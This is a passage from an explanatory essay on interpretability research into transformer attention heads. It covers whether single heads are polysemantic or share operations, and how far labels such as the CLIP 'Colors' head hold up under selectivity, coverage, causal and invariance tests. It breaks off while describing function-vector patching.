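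These dictionaries describe much larger models than GPT-2 small, and researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, so that number isn't a count of the concepts in a model. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on their four-layer model with transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a dictionary of simple features. When the dictionaries grew from 4,000 entries to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, because broad features split into narrower ones. Their own method, which divides up the weights, produced 6,500 to 7,000 pieces even when they varied its capacity eightfold. That is still far more than the model's 24 heads.

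There are therefore too few heads for every feature to have its own. A colour head is still possible, because one head could handle colour while the other 143 handled everything else. The heads also don't have to divide all the features among themselves, since embeddings and MLPs can represent a feature that no head specialises in.

A head's width also limits what it can write. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV circuit takes a vector from the 768-dimensional stream, compresses it to 64 dimensions and maps the result back. Its matrix therefore has a rank of at most 64, and everything the head writes lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace. That subspace still has room for much more than one concept.

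Suppose a head can write in only two dimensions, and puts information about years along $(1,0)$ and about line breaks along $(0,1)$. A later component that reads only the first coordinate gets only the information about years. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its jobs. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs, without superposition.

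The softmax restricts a head more than its rank does. At each position, a head has only one set of attention weights, which sum to one, so two tasks compete for weight only when they require attention to different positions from the same token.

### Years, split words and line breaks

The line-width head, an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, is a clear example. When Luger and colleagues examined its behaviour on ordinary text, they found three jobs:

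- *Years:* the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- *Split words:* in "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
- *Line breaks:* the head attends from a line break to the previous one, which is the job researchers already knew about.

Attention patterns alone don't prove that these jobs are distinct, because different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. The researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three jobs. They had labelled the pairs using simple rules about the tokens, so the labels didn't depend on the clusters. Few of the examples they looked at fell outside the three jobs.

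Handling years and handling split words seem to be separate jobs, even though in both the head connects pieces that the tokeniser has separated. The clusters support this, and so does a test on the head's weights. After projection through those weights, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years. Line breaks would also be hard to describe as a case of connecting separated pieces.

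Each job starts from a different kind of token, so the three rarely compete for attention. This may help make the combination workable.

Even for a single job, the description was incomplete. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cut-off they don't explain. The tokeniser splits all these years in the same way, and feature attributions on individual examples had been consistent with the head handling them all.

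### How many heads have several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic. For each layer, they joined the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to break that vector into features. A feature's direction $d_i$ then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

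$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

If the slices for three heads have lengths 6, 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.6.

For each head, the researchers inspected the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, or about 10 per cent. In the first four layers, most features concerned single tokens or pairs of tokens, though some responded to specific verbs or to fragments of names. More complex grammatical and semantic features appeared in the middle layers.

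The estimate depends on a person deciding whether ten features are related. A common purpose might not be obvious from such a small sample, and the autoencoder may have learned some misleading features, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because ten related features don't prove a head does nothing else.

Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoder. The features for head 10.2 (counting layers and heads from zero) suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. They built a dataset for each task and ablated the heads in that layer one at a time. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

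Anyone who had run only the digit test would probably have called 10.2 a digit-copying head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that ablating a polysemantic head shows that the head is important, but not what it does. It adds that each head seems to have more functions in larger models, which would make the problem worse, but the evidence here comes from one small model and a few case studies.

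### How several heads can share a job

Two heads can together perform an operation that neither performs alone. Suppose two heads attend from "is" to the nouns "banana" and "taxi":

| | Attention to "banana" | Attention to "taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 × A − 0.8 × B | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose both heads read the same property of each noun and write it along the same direction, A with a strength of 1.8 and B with a strength of −0.8. The contributions from "taxi" cancel, so the stream at "is" receives only the banana's property. Someone studying either head alone would see it attend to both nouns and would miss that the two heads together copy only from the banana. Along another direction, the same heads could copy only from the taxi, with strengths of −0.2 and 1.2.

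Attention superposition is the hypothesis that real models, like my two-noun example, spread operations over several heads and use each head in several operations. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for layers that carry out more operations than the number of heads they use, so they would not apply it to that example.

 

Toy models show that a model can perform more operations than it has heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which two heads carry out five operations. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer model with a 64-dimensional residual stream and eight heads per layer, trained to match images from 12,800 classes with their labels. On average, the second-layer heads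 all attended to the correct label, but none did so perfectly, and they behaved quite differently from one another on individual examples. The researchers suspect that the model stores the pairings in superposition across the heads, but they call their evidence preliminary.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that spreading relations over many small heads reduces interference between those relations when the residual stream is narrow relative to what it has to represent.

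### Replacing a layer's heads with thousands of units

He and colleagues looked for shared operations in real models by training a replacement for each attention layer. Their method, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, uses thousands of very simple heads, which they call units. Each unit $h$ reads one direction $w_v^h$ from the stream and writes one direction $w_o^h$ back:

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^h\,(x_j\cdot w_v^h),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K}z_i^h\,w_o^h .$$

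Only the $K$ units with the largest $z_i^h$ are active at a given token, and training makes their combined output match that of the original layer. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in a layer, with 128 active at a time.

Many units are narrower versions of known heads, such as one that continues repeated sequences only when the next word is "you". Some come close to representing a topic. One unit in Pythia-160M handles Apple and its products, and one in Llama-3.1-8B carries information from words about the presidency to all later tokens in a sentence. If any part of an attention layer corresponds to a topic, it may be a unit like these rather than a whole head.

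However, the units' attention patterns are not independent. Cutting the size of the QK circuit made the replacement much worse, so He and colleagues kept it at full size and had groups of units share one. In Pythia-160M, 64 units share each circuit. A unit can seem to attend only to presidents even when it also attends to other words, because the direction it reads has a value near zero at those words. If its attention is split equally between "president" and "weather", and the direction has a value of 4 at the first word and 0 at the second, the contributions are 2 and 0.

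He and colleagues traced each unit to its original heads by estimating every head's contribution and counting how many heads it took to account for 90 per cent of the unit. They report in the main text that about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads, but in their detailed count for Pythia-160M the share is about half. A quarter of the units needed two heads, an eighth needed three and another eighth needed more.

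Some of this spread may not be superposition. The unit for "you" comes almost equally from two induction heads, which may be doing the same job. But heads that look like duplicates can also respond under different conditions. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. One responded strongly only when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before, while the other responded to a single repeated token. When the researchers changed real text so that only one token still matched, the first head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

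### Anthropic's evidence for shared operations

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update on Anthropic's research, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues directly tested whether describing attention one head at a time is good enough. They trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature reads a property at one token and moves it to others using a weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns, much like the mix of heads A and B in the two-noun example.

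When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because a mix of patterns is more flexible than one, so the loss of interpretability is better evidence that the restriction breaks up real operations.

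The sharing may extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the values that heads extract in two layers, and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. This could mean that heads in different layers share operations, or that the two layers read some of the same content from the residual stream, which a joint autoencoder would need to represent only once.

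The update's researchers became more confident that attention superposition exists, but they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they suspected it too but had no confirmed example in a real language model. These positions are compatible. The transcoders show that descriptions using several heads are more compact, but a confirmed example would be a specific behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

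Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token behaviour across several heads, and their ablation is good evidence that the heads share it. But one of those heads is recognisable as a previous-token head by itself, so this isn't quite an example of a behaviour that can be identified only by looking at several heads together.

### Heads with one operation and many topics

A head that works on many topics may still have only one function. Anthropic researchers had identified a middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the ordinary text on which this head was most active. The head also worked on sentiment labels and on dialogue between two speakers.

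This head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud, not separate clusters like those of the line-width head. In the examples the researchers examined, its OV circuit always copied what was at the attended token. Its QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where it was about to produce such content.

The features involved differed completely from one example to the next, so the researchers checked how the head's weights transform them. Features almost at right angles in the residual stream became similar after the head turned them into keys. As a simplified example of how this can happen, let "correct answer" be $(1,0,0.3)$ and "correct sentiment label" be $(0,1,0.3)$, where the third coordinate stands for relevance. Their cosine similarity is 0.08. If the key weights keep only the third coordinate, both features produce the same key,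 0.3, and the head can't distinguish them.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what is about to come up. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text.

This head also makes the 90 per cent estimate for GPT-2 small harder to interpret. Features for multiple-choice answers, sentiment and dialogue would look unrelated on a list of ten, so a similar head in GPT-2 small could easily count as polysemantic. The estimate may therefore include both heads that perform several operations and heads that apply one operation to several topics.

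The broadcast heads in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are an even more general case. Gurnee and colleagues searched the workspace layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for heads that copy the Jacobian lens's word directions from one token to another. They scored each head by how strongly its OV circuit amplifies these directions and by how well it preserves them. For the second score, they passed each direction $v_i$ through the head and ranked all the word directions by their similarity to the result. If $r_i$ is the rank of $v_i$ itself among $N$ directions, the score is

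$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

minus the same score for random directions, so that a head that copies everything gets no credit. If "spider" goes in and the output is closest to "spider", that direction contributes 1. If "spider" comes only third, it contributes a third.

The researchers took the top 1 per cent of heads on these two measures and set their outputs to zero. At the most affected layers, 33 per cent of the lens's top 25 words dropped out, compared with 14 per cent when they removed random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

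Some of the effect on the readout is expected, because the researchers chose the heads for copying exactly these directions. In a more independent test, they injected a concept into the model's activations and measured how often the model could report it. The success rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent when they removed the broadcast heads, but did not fall when they removed random heads. They searched only the workspace layers, so early heads might or might not do something similar.

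The labels "copies what is relevant" and "relays concepts between tokens" describe operations rather than topics. So do the names of the best-known classes of heads, such as "duplicate-token" and "name-mover". Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven such classes in GPT-2 small. *HydraHead* (2026) cites this finding, and evidence that most heads in some models can be removed with little loss, to defend heads as meaningful functional units. Because the classes are named for operations, this evidence supports functional labels more than conceptual ones.

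Even a label that describes what a head does can be incomplete. Successor heads are named for one operation that they apply to several topics, such as turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but He and colleagues point out that the same heads also handle acronyms, copying and numerical comparisons.

### What would show that a better unit exists

Luger and colleagues propose a direct test on the line-width head. The test is to find weights for three separate heads, each doing one of the three jobs, and show that together they reproduce the original head's output. A harder goal is a procedure that does this for any head and also recovers operations shared between heads.

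A decomposition can reproduce a model's output using parts that the model doesn't really have, so Bushnaq and colleagues also require that a prediction survive the removal of any combination of the pieces it supposedly doesn't need. Their decomposition of the whole four-layer model passes this test only in part. With every piece switched on, it predicts as well as the original model did after 82 per cent of its training. With the supposedly unneeded pieces wholly or partly removed, it predicts only as well as the original did after 8 to 27 per cent of its training, depending on the method of removal. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination to remove, the decomposed model was fairly robust after 20 search steps but broke down completely by 160.

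A better unit must also be the right size. Lorsa's units and the transcoder's features each write along one direction, so they split a broad operation such as induction into many parts, one for each word or group of words. Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head performs a single operation that needs many dimensions. To look for a natural size, Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by the heads that carried them. They found a continuous range of group sizes, rather than the many small groups and few large ones they had expected.

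In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat each head as a channel that opens only when the tokens involved match particular directions in its QK and OV circuits, rather than assigning it to one of a fixed list of types. The directions come from singular value decomposition and place every head in a continuous space where researchers can compare heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits individual heads into components. In one of GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads, a component that responds mainly to "John" contributed most to the attention between two occurrences of "John", and ablating it greatly weakened that attention. In this example, at least, a general operation depends on a component specific to one word.

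The most convincing evidence for a new unit would be a correct prediction that an account based on whole heads had missed, and Kissane and colleagues provide one. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small uses position to locate the repeated name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but they couldn't say what kind of positional information it uses. The autoencoder's features suggested that the model relies on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

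Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. Changing the names and adding filler text in two places preserved 93 per cent of the outputs' effect on the model's preference for the correct name, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.

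## Attention heads labelled as colour heads

One attention head in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is labelled "Colors". It is probably the best case for reading a single head as a concept. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) found it by splitting CLIP's image vector into contributions from individual heads and matching each contribution with English phrases.

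### Splitting an image vector into heads

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Contrastive training places their vectors in a shared space, with each image close to its own caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors for phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the closest.

The image encoder is a transformer with one position for each patch of the image and one extra position, the class token. The final state at the class token, multiplied by a fixed matrix $P$, is the image vector. Like any residual stream, that state is a running sum, so the image vector is one too. Leaving out normalisation,

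$$M(I)=P\,z^{0}+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c^{l,h}+\sum_{l}P\,\mathrm{MLP}^{l},\qquad c^{l,h}=\sum_{i}a_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1},$$

where $z^0$ is the class token's starting vector, $z_i^{l-1}$ is the state at position $i$ before layer $l$, $a_i^{l,h}$ is the attention from the class token to that position, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's OV circuit. This is the image version of direct logit attribution, except that each $c^{l,h}$ lies in the space that CLIP uses for captions, so researchers can compare a head's contribution with a whole phrase instead of a single token.

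Gandelsman and colleagues then checked which contributions matter in ViT-L, a version of CLIP with 24 layers of 16 heads. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, so they examined only the 64 heads in those four layers.

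Because of this choice, the study can't show whether CLIP has early colour heads. Earlier layers may do most of the colour detection through their indirect effects. Because CLIP's training requires its last state to describe the image, late heads that write nameable properties are less surprising than they would be in a language model.

### How TEXTSPAN chooses descriptions

The algorithm that describes each head, TEXTSPAN, works as follows:

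1. Record the head's contribution $c$ for many images.
2. Encode a pool of 3,498 phrases with CLIP's text encoder, and project each one onto the space that the head's contributions span. Call the results $r$.
3. For each phrase, take the dot product $r\cdot c$ for every image, and choose the phrase whose dot products vary most between images.
4. Remove the chosen phrase's direction from every contribution, $c\leftarrow c-\frac{c\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$, and from every other phrase in the same way.
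5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, and the pool contains "red" at $(1,0)$, "warm tones" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "dog" at $(0,1)$. The variances of the contributions' dot products with each description are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "warm tones" and 1 for "dog", so TEXTSPAN chooses "red". Removing that direction leaves only the second coordinate of each contribution and shrinks "warm tones" to $(0,0.6)$. The variances are now 0.36 for "warm tones" and 1 for "dog", so TEXTSPAN chooses "dog" next.

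Later phrases in the list describe only the variance that earlier ones left over, which in this example is a tenth of the total. The list therefore doesn't rank phrases by how well they fit the head, and "warm tones" fitted the original contributions far better than "dog" did. TEXTSPAN also returns the best phrases in the pool even when none of them fits well. It produces only a list of phrases, as *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out, and the label "Colors" came from people who read that list.

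### What the "Colors" head responds to

The head is number 11 in layer 22, the second-to-last layer, with heads and layers both numbered from zero. Its first five descriptions are "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop", "High-contrast black and white" and "Image with a red color".

To test whether such heads track what their lists describe, Gandelsman and colleagues used them to search for images. They scored the similarity between two images $I$ and $I'$ as $c(I)\cdot c(I')$, using only one head's contribution. For the same starting image, the colour head retrieved pictures of black-and-white objects, while a head labelled "Counting" retrieved pictures of two objects. The two heads carry different information, although the evidence is a selection of examples without a quantitative measure.

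In a second check, the researchers replaced the contributions of all 64 heads at once, projecting each onto 60 of that head's descriptions, and replaced the rest of the image vector with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 per cent for the intact model. This is limited evidence for the descriptions, because each head in ViT-L can write to only 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of that space whatever the phrases mean. Better evidence is that the phrases preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions did at every list length. But the task was to recognise objects, so a wrong description of one colour head would hardly affect the result.

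The colour label may be wrong. Only one of the five descriptions, red, names a hue. The others concern greys, white, sepia and contrast, and a head that separates black-and-white or vintage photographs from ordinary ones could produce the same list. The retrieved pictures of black-and-white objects are consistent with either kind of head.

The pool of phrases may also have favoured colour. Gandelsman and colleagues first had ChatGPT write general image descriptions. After noticing patterns in the results, they asked it for more phrases of the same kinds, including more colours. Adding phrases can't change how a head varies. But if the pool has many phrases about colour and few about lighting or film stock, TEXTSPAN may use colour phrases to describe a head that responds to lighting.

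There is also more than one candidate. In the full results, three other heads have lists made up mostly of colours:

| Head | First five descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 0 | black and white, sepia, red, charcoal grey, pastel |
| Layer 21, head 9 | blue, purple, pink, orange, black and white |
| Layer 22, head 10 | yellow, orange, cold green, pink, sepia |
| Layer 22, head 11 ("Colors") | charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrop, black and white, red |

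Heads 21.9 and 22.10 look more like hue detectors than the head labelled as a colour head does. If these lists are accurate, CLIP splits colour processing among several late heads, some of which may deal mainly with tone.

Many of the 64 lists have no common theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the head has no coherent property, the pool lacks the right phrases, or several heads have a clear role only when considered together. They also acknowledge that they measured only direct effects.

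The paper reports a causal test of the heads labelled as tracking location, but no comparable test of the colour heads. The test used bird photographs in which the background often misleads the model. Ablating the direct contributions of every location head raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts. The labels therefore did identify useful heads to remove, although a lucky random choice achieved about 40 per cent of the gain.

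### A more consistent list in a smaller model

*DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied TEXTSPAN to the last four layers of ViT-B/16, a 12-layer CLIP model. The descriptions for its "Color Head", head 10 in the last layer, are more convincing: cold green tones, red, charcoal grey, yellow, blue and platinum silver. Such consistency seems unusual in models of this size. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) found that 56% of heads in a ViT-L model had at least three descriptions that fit their label, compared with 35% and 17% in two ViT-B/16 models trained on different data.

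To avoid choosing categories by hand, Ma and colleagues grouped the phrases automatically by meaning. They got twelve groups, and kept colour, shape, texture, object and location as the most useful for recognising images. They then measured how specialised a head is by its concept entropy,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the head's phrases that lie closest to group $j$. A head with only colour phrases scores 0, and one with phrases spread evenly over four groups scores 2.

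One of the twelve groups was photographic style, separate from colour. For the "Colors" head in ViT-L, if we count charcoal grey and red as colours and the other three descriptions as style, the entropy is 0.97, close to the value of 1 for an even split between two groups. I sorted the five phrases myself, so the number is only illustrative, but it shows how much the label depends on how we separate colour from style.

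Ma and colleagues used the labels to adapt CLIP to new tasks. They added trainable tokens for the five attributes. Of these, heads labelled as colour heads could use only the colour token, and unspecialised heads could use none. This gave a combined score of 82.7 per cent on familiar and new classes, compared with 80.9 per cent when every head could use all the new tokens and 80.7 per cent when no head could use any.

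Treating heads differently evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't test whether the colour label is correct. A better control would shuffle the labels between heads, keeping the same number of each kind. If the score stayed near 82.7 per cent, the benefit would come from restricting some heads, whatever they represent.

### Removing colour words from captions

CLIP only compares images with text. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for colour heads in models that write text, and changed those heads to see the effect. Their main vision-language model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines an image encoder with the language model Mistral-7B.

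They start from a list of colour words and take the unembedding direction $u_w$ of each one. For a given head, they collect its outputs $h_i$ over many images, averaging over the image patches, and choose the word that aligns best with all of them:

$$w^{*}=\arg\max_w\sum_i\left|h_i\cdot u_w\right| .$$

The method chooses a word, fits the head's outputs as closely as possible with that word's direction, and subtracts the fit. It then chooses the next word from what remains, refitting all the chosen words after each choice. The head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that colour words explain. With a single example and a single step, the method is the same as the logit lens, so it extends the lens to many examples and several words at once.

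The researchers then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs while the model wrote captions. Reversing 16 of the language model's 1,024 heads cut the number of colour words to 18 per cent of the original. Caption quality, measured by similarity to human-written captions, stayed at 91 per cent of the original. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost the word "pink" and was otherwise unchanged. Reversing 16 random heads from the same layers raised the number of colour words slightly, to a median of 115 per cent. Reversing heads chosen with a simpler version of the logit lens reduced the number only to 76 per cent.

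This is good evidence that the selected heads help produce colour words. Multiplying their outputs by five instead of reversing them increased the number of colour words by 39 per cent, and doing so with 32 heads increased it by 144 per cent.

However, this result is for a group of heads, and the researchers didn't test whether reversing any one head would have been enough. The effect grew as they reversed more heads. Reversing eight left 27 per cent of the colour words, 16 left 18 per cent and 32 left 14 per cent. Since many heads are polysemantic, each of the 16 may also have other functions.

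Reversing a head is also a stronger intervention than removing it. Suppose that after "wearing a", "pink" scores 4 and "sweater" scores 2, and that the selected heads contribute 1.5 to the score of "pink". Removing these heads would lower "pink" to 2.5, which is still the higher score, but reversing them would lower it to 1, and the model would write "sweater". The experiment therefore shows that the heads can suppress colour words, but it may exaggerate how much the model normally depends on these heads.

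A caption without colour words doesn't show that the model no longer represents colour. It might still answer correctly if asked whether the sweater matched the dog's collar. The method selects heads by how well their outputs line up with colour words, so it could miss a head that represents colour in another direction and passes it to later layers. The head outputs come from image patches, where the model isn't generating text, so the selected heads may do more than choose the next word. But the researchers reversed these heads throughout, and they suggest limiting the change to image patches in future work.

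The effect varies between models. The table gives the colour words that remained, as a percentage of the original number:

| Model | 8 heads reversed | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 27 | 18 | 14 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 23 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14 | 42 | 44 |
| Gemma3-12B | 33 | 41 | 106 |

Reversing more heads made the method less effective in Qwen and Gemma. Basile and colleagues point out that these models have fewer heads, and that reversing too many can disrupt captions in general. Reversing 32 random heads in Gemma reduced caption quality to a quarter of its original level.

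A poor choice of words can also make the method select the wrong heads. When the researchers looked for heads related to sentiment in Gemma, words that the tokeniser splits caused the method to select heads that write individual letters, so they had to limit the list to single-token words.

### Answering a question about colour without a colour head

A model can also process colour using heads that aren't specific to colour. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium a worked example, then a list of different objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time.

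The researchers used path patching to trace the answer. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before. "Content gatherer" heads at the end of the prompt then collect information about which object the question is about, and mover heads attend to the colour words and copy one of them to the output. Blocking the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among three colours, while blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9 per cent.

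Most of this circuit also completes the sentence about Mary and John, where the answer is a name. The researchers report that the two tasks share 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. The 32 appear to be all the heads in either circuit, because the other seven are four used only in the names task and three used only in the colour task. If so, the colour circuit has 28 heads, and 25 of them, or 89 per cent, also help with names.

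Part of this overlap could reflect heads that are useful for every task. To check, Merullo and colleagues traced two more tasks. Of the 18 components used to choose a year later than a given one, four also belong to the colour circuit. Of the 16 used to name a country's capital, four belong to both the colour and the names circuits. These proportions aren't directly comparable with the 78 per cent, since they are taken from the added task's components alone, but the overlap is much smaller.

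The researchers also used the shared circuit to correct the model's mistakes in the colour task. In the names task, inhibition heads stop the mover heads from attending to the wrong name, and a "negative mover" directly lowers that name's score. In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and the negative mover is mostly inactive. When the researchers forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent and the model made no new mistakes.

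This is useful as a test of the circuit but isn't a practical improvement, because someone has to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours. Changing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, which is unsurprising because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent. When the researchers changed all four, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The same connections therefore seem to work for both colours and names.

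Head 19.15, one of the mover heads, copies names and helps to produce capital cities, but a researcher who looked only at prompts about colour might well call it the "brown head". It attends too strongly to "brown", and to a lesser extent "orange", and copies them even when they are wrong.

These results don't contradict the evidence from CLIP, because GPT-2 only has to find a colour word in the prompt and copy it, whereas CLIP has to get the colour from the image. The overlap may also depend on model size. The tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads still did the same kind of copying.

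### Four tests for a colour head

Each study tests something different, and none of them tests everything that the name "colour head" implies. A head that deserves the name should pass four tests:

- *Selectivity:* when the head has a strong effect on ordinary images or text, colour is usually involved.
- *Coverage:* the head accounts for a large part of what the model does with colour.
- *Causal specificity:* removing the head damages the model's handling of colour much more than its other abilities.
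- *Invariance:* the head responds to the same colour in different words, objects and kinds of image.

The two CLIP studies provide the best evidence of selectivity, because TEXTSPAN describes how a head's output varies over many images, including those where its response is weak. But the published lists omit how much of the variation the colour phrases explain, and concept entropy counts every phrase equally, whether it explains half the variance or almost none. The score in *Head Pursuit* does measure variance, but the researchers use it to rank heads, and the top-ranked head could still do mostly other things. GPT-2's mover heads are not selective for colour, since they also copy names.

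Coverage is a problem for every single-head label. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that CLIP locates the right object better by colour than by shape, material, size or position, so a colour head has a good deal of behaviour to account for. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't measure how much of that behaviour passes through head 22.11, but three other heads also have colour lists, so the share may be modest. Ma and colleagues didn't measure coverage either. The 16 heads in LLaVA cover much more as a group, but only for colour words in captions. The GPT-2 circuit covers one kind of question, which the model answers correctly only half the time.

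Neither CLIP study tested whether ablating a colour head damages the model's handling of colour more than its handling of, say, shape and texture. Such a test would also need results for other heads, because *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a CLIP model one at a time and found that some removals improved image retrieval, by up to 1.2 per cent. *Head Pursuit* comes closest, since it also tested random heads and measured caption quality. However, Basile and colleagues did not report whether words for size or material also disappeared, and a caption can lose several adjectives and still resemble what a person would write. In GPT-2, blocking the content gatherers did ruin the answers about colour, but these heads serve to identify the object in question.

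There is stronger causal evidence for heads that respond to text in images. CLIP may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" across it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the heads that respond most to written words, left the intermediate cases unlabelled, and stopped the selected heads from reading the image patches. Average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on one set of misleading images and fell by only one percentage point on ordinary images. The intervention changed the behaviour that the label describes and left most other behaviour intact, although here too the label applies to a group of heads.

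Invariance has the least evidence. Basile and colleagues seem to have counted the same colour words that they used to select the heads, so "crimson" or "the colour of rust" might have survived the intervention. For toxic language, however, they counted words that they had kept out of the selection. Reversing 16 heads reduced those words to 78 per cent of their original number on one dataset and 65 per cent on another, so at least some of these groups of heads affect words outside the list used to select them. In GPT-2, head 19.15 behaves differently for different colour words.

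The test would be easy to run on CLIP with edited photographs. A researcher could take a photograph of a red car, make a blue version and a black-and-white version, and compare a head's outputs for these three images and a photograph of a blue chair. The output of a head for hue should change when the car changes colour and be similar for the blue car and the blue chair. A head for photographic style should give nearly the same output for the red and blue cars and a very different one for the black-and-white version.

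## Heads that encode a concept and heads that produce the answer

Two of the four tests for a colour head, invariance and causal specificity, can pick out different heads. A head that gives the same output for a concept however the prompt is worded may have little effect on the answer, while the output of a head that strongly affects the answer may change completely with the wording. Researchers have found both kinds by studying in-context learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model has to do the same task with a new word.

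### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about the task. Much of their work used GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They selected heads by activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate task $t$, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average $\bar a_h^{\,t}$.
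2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{effect}(h)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t})-P(y\mid\tilde p).$$

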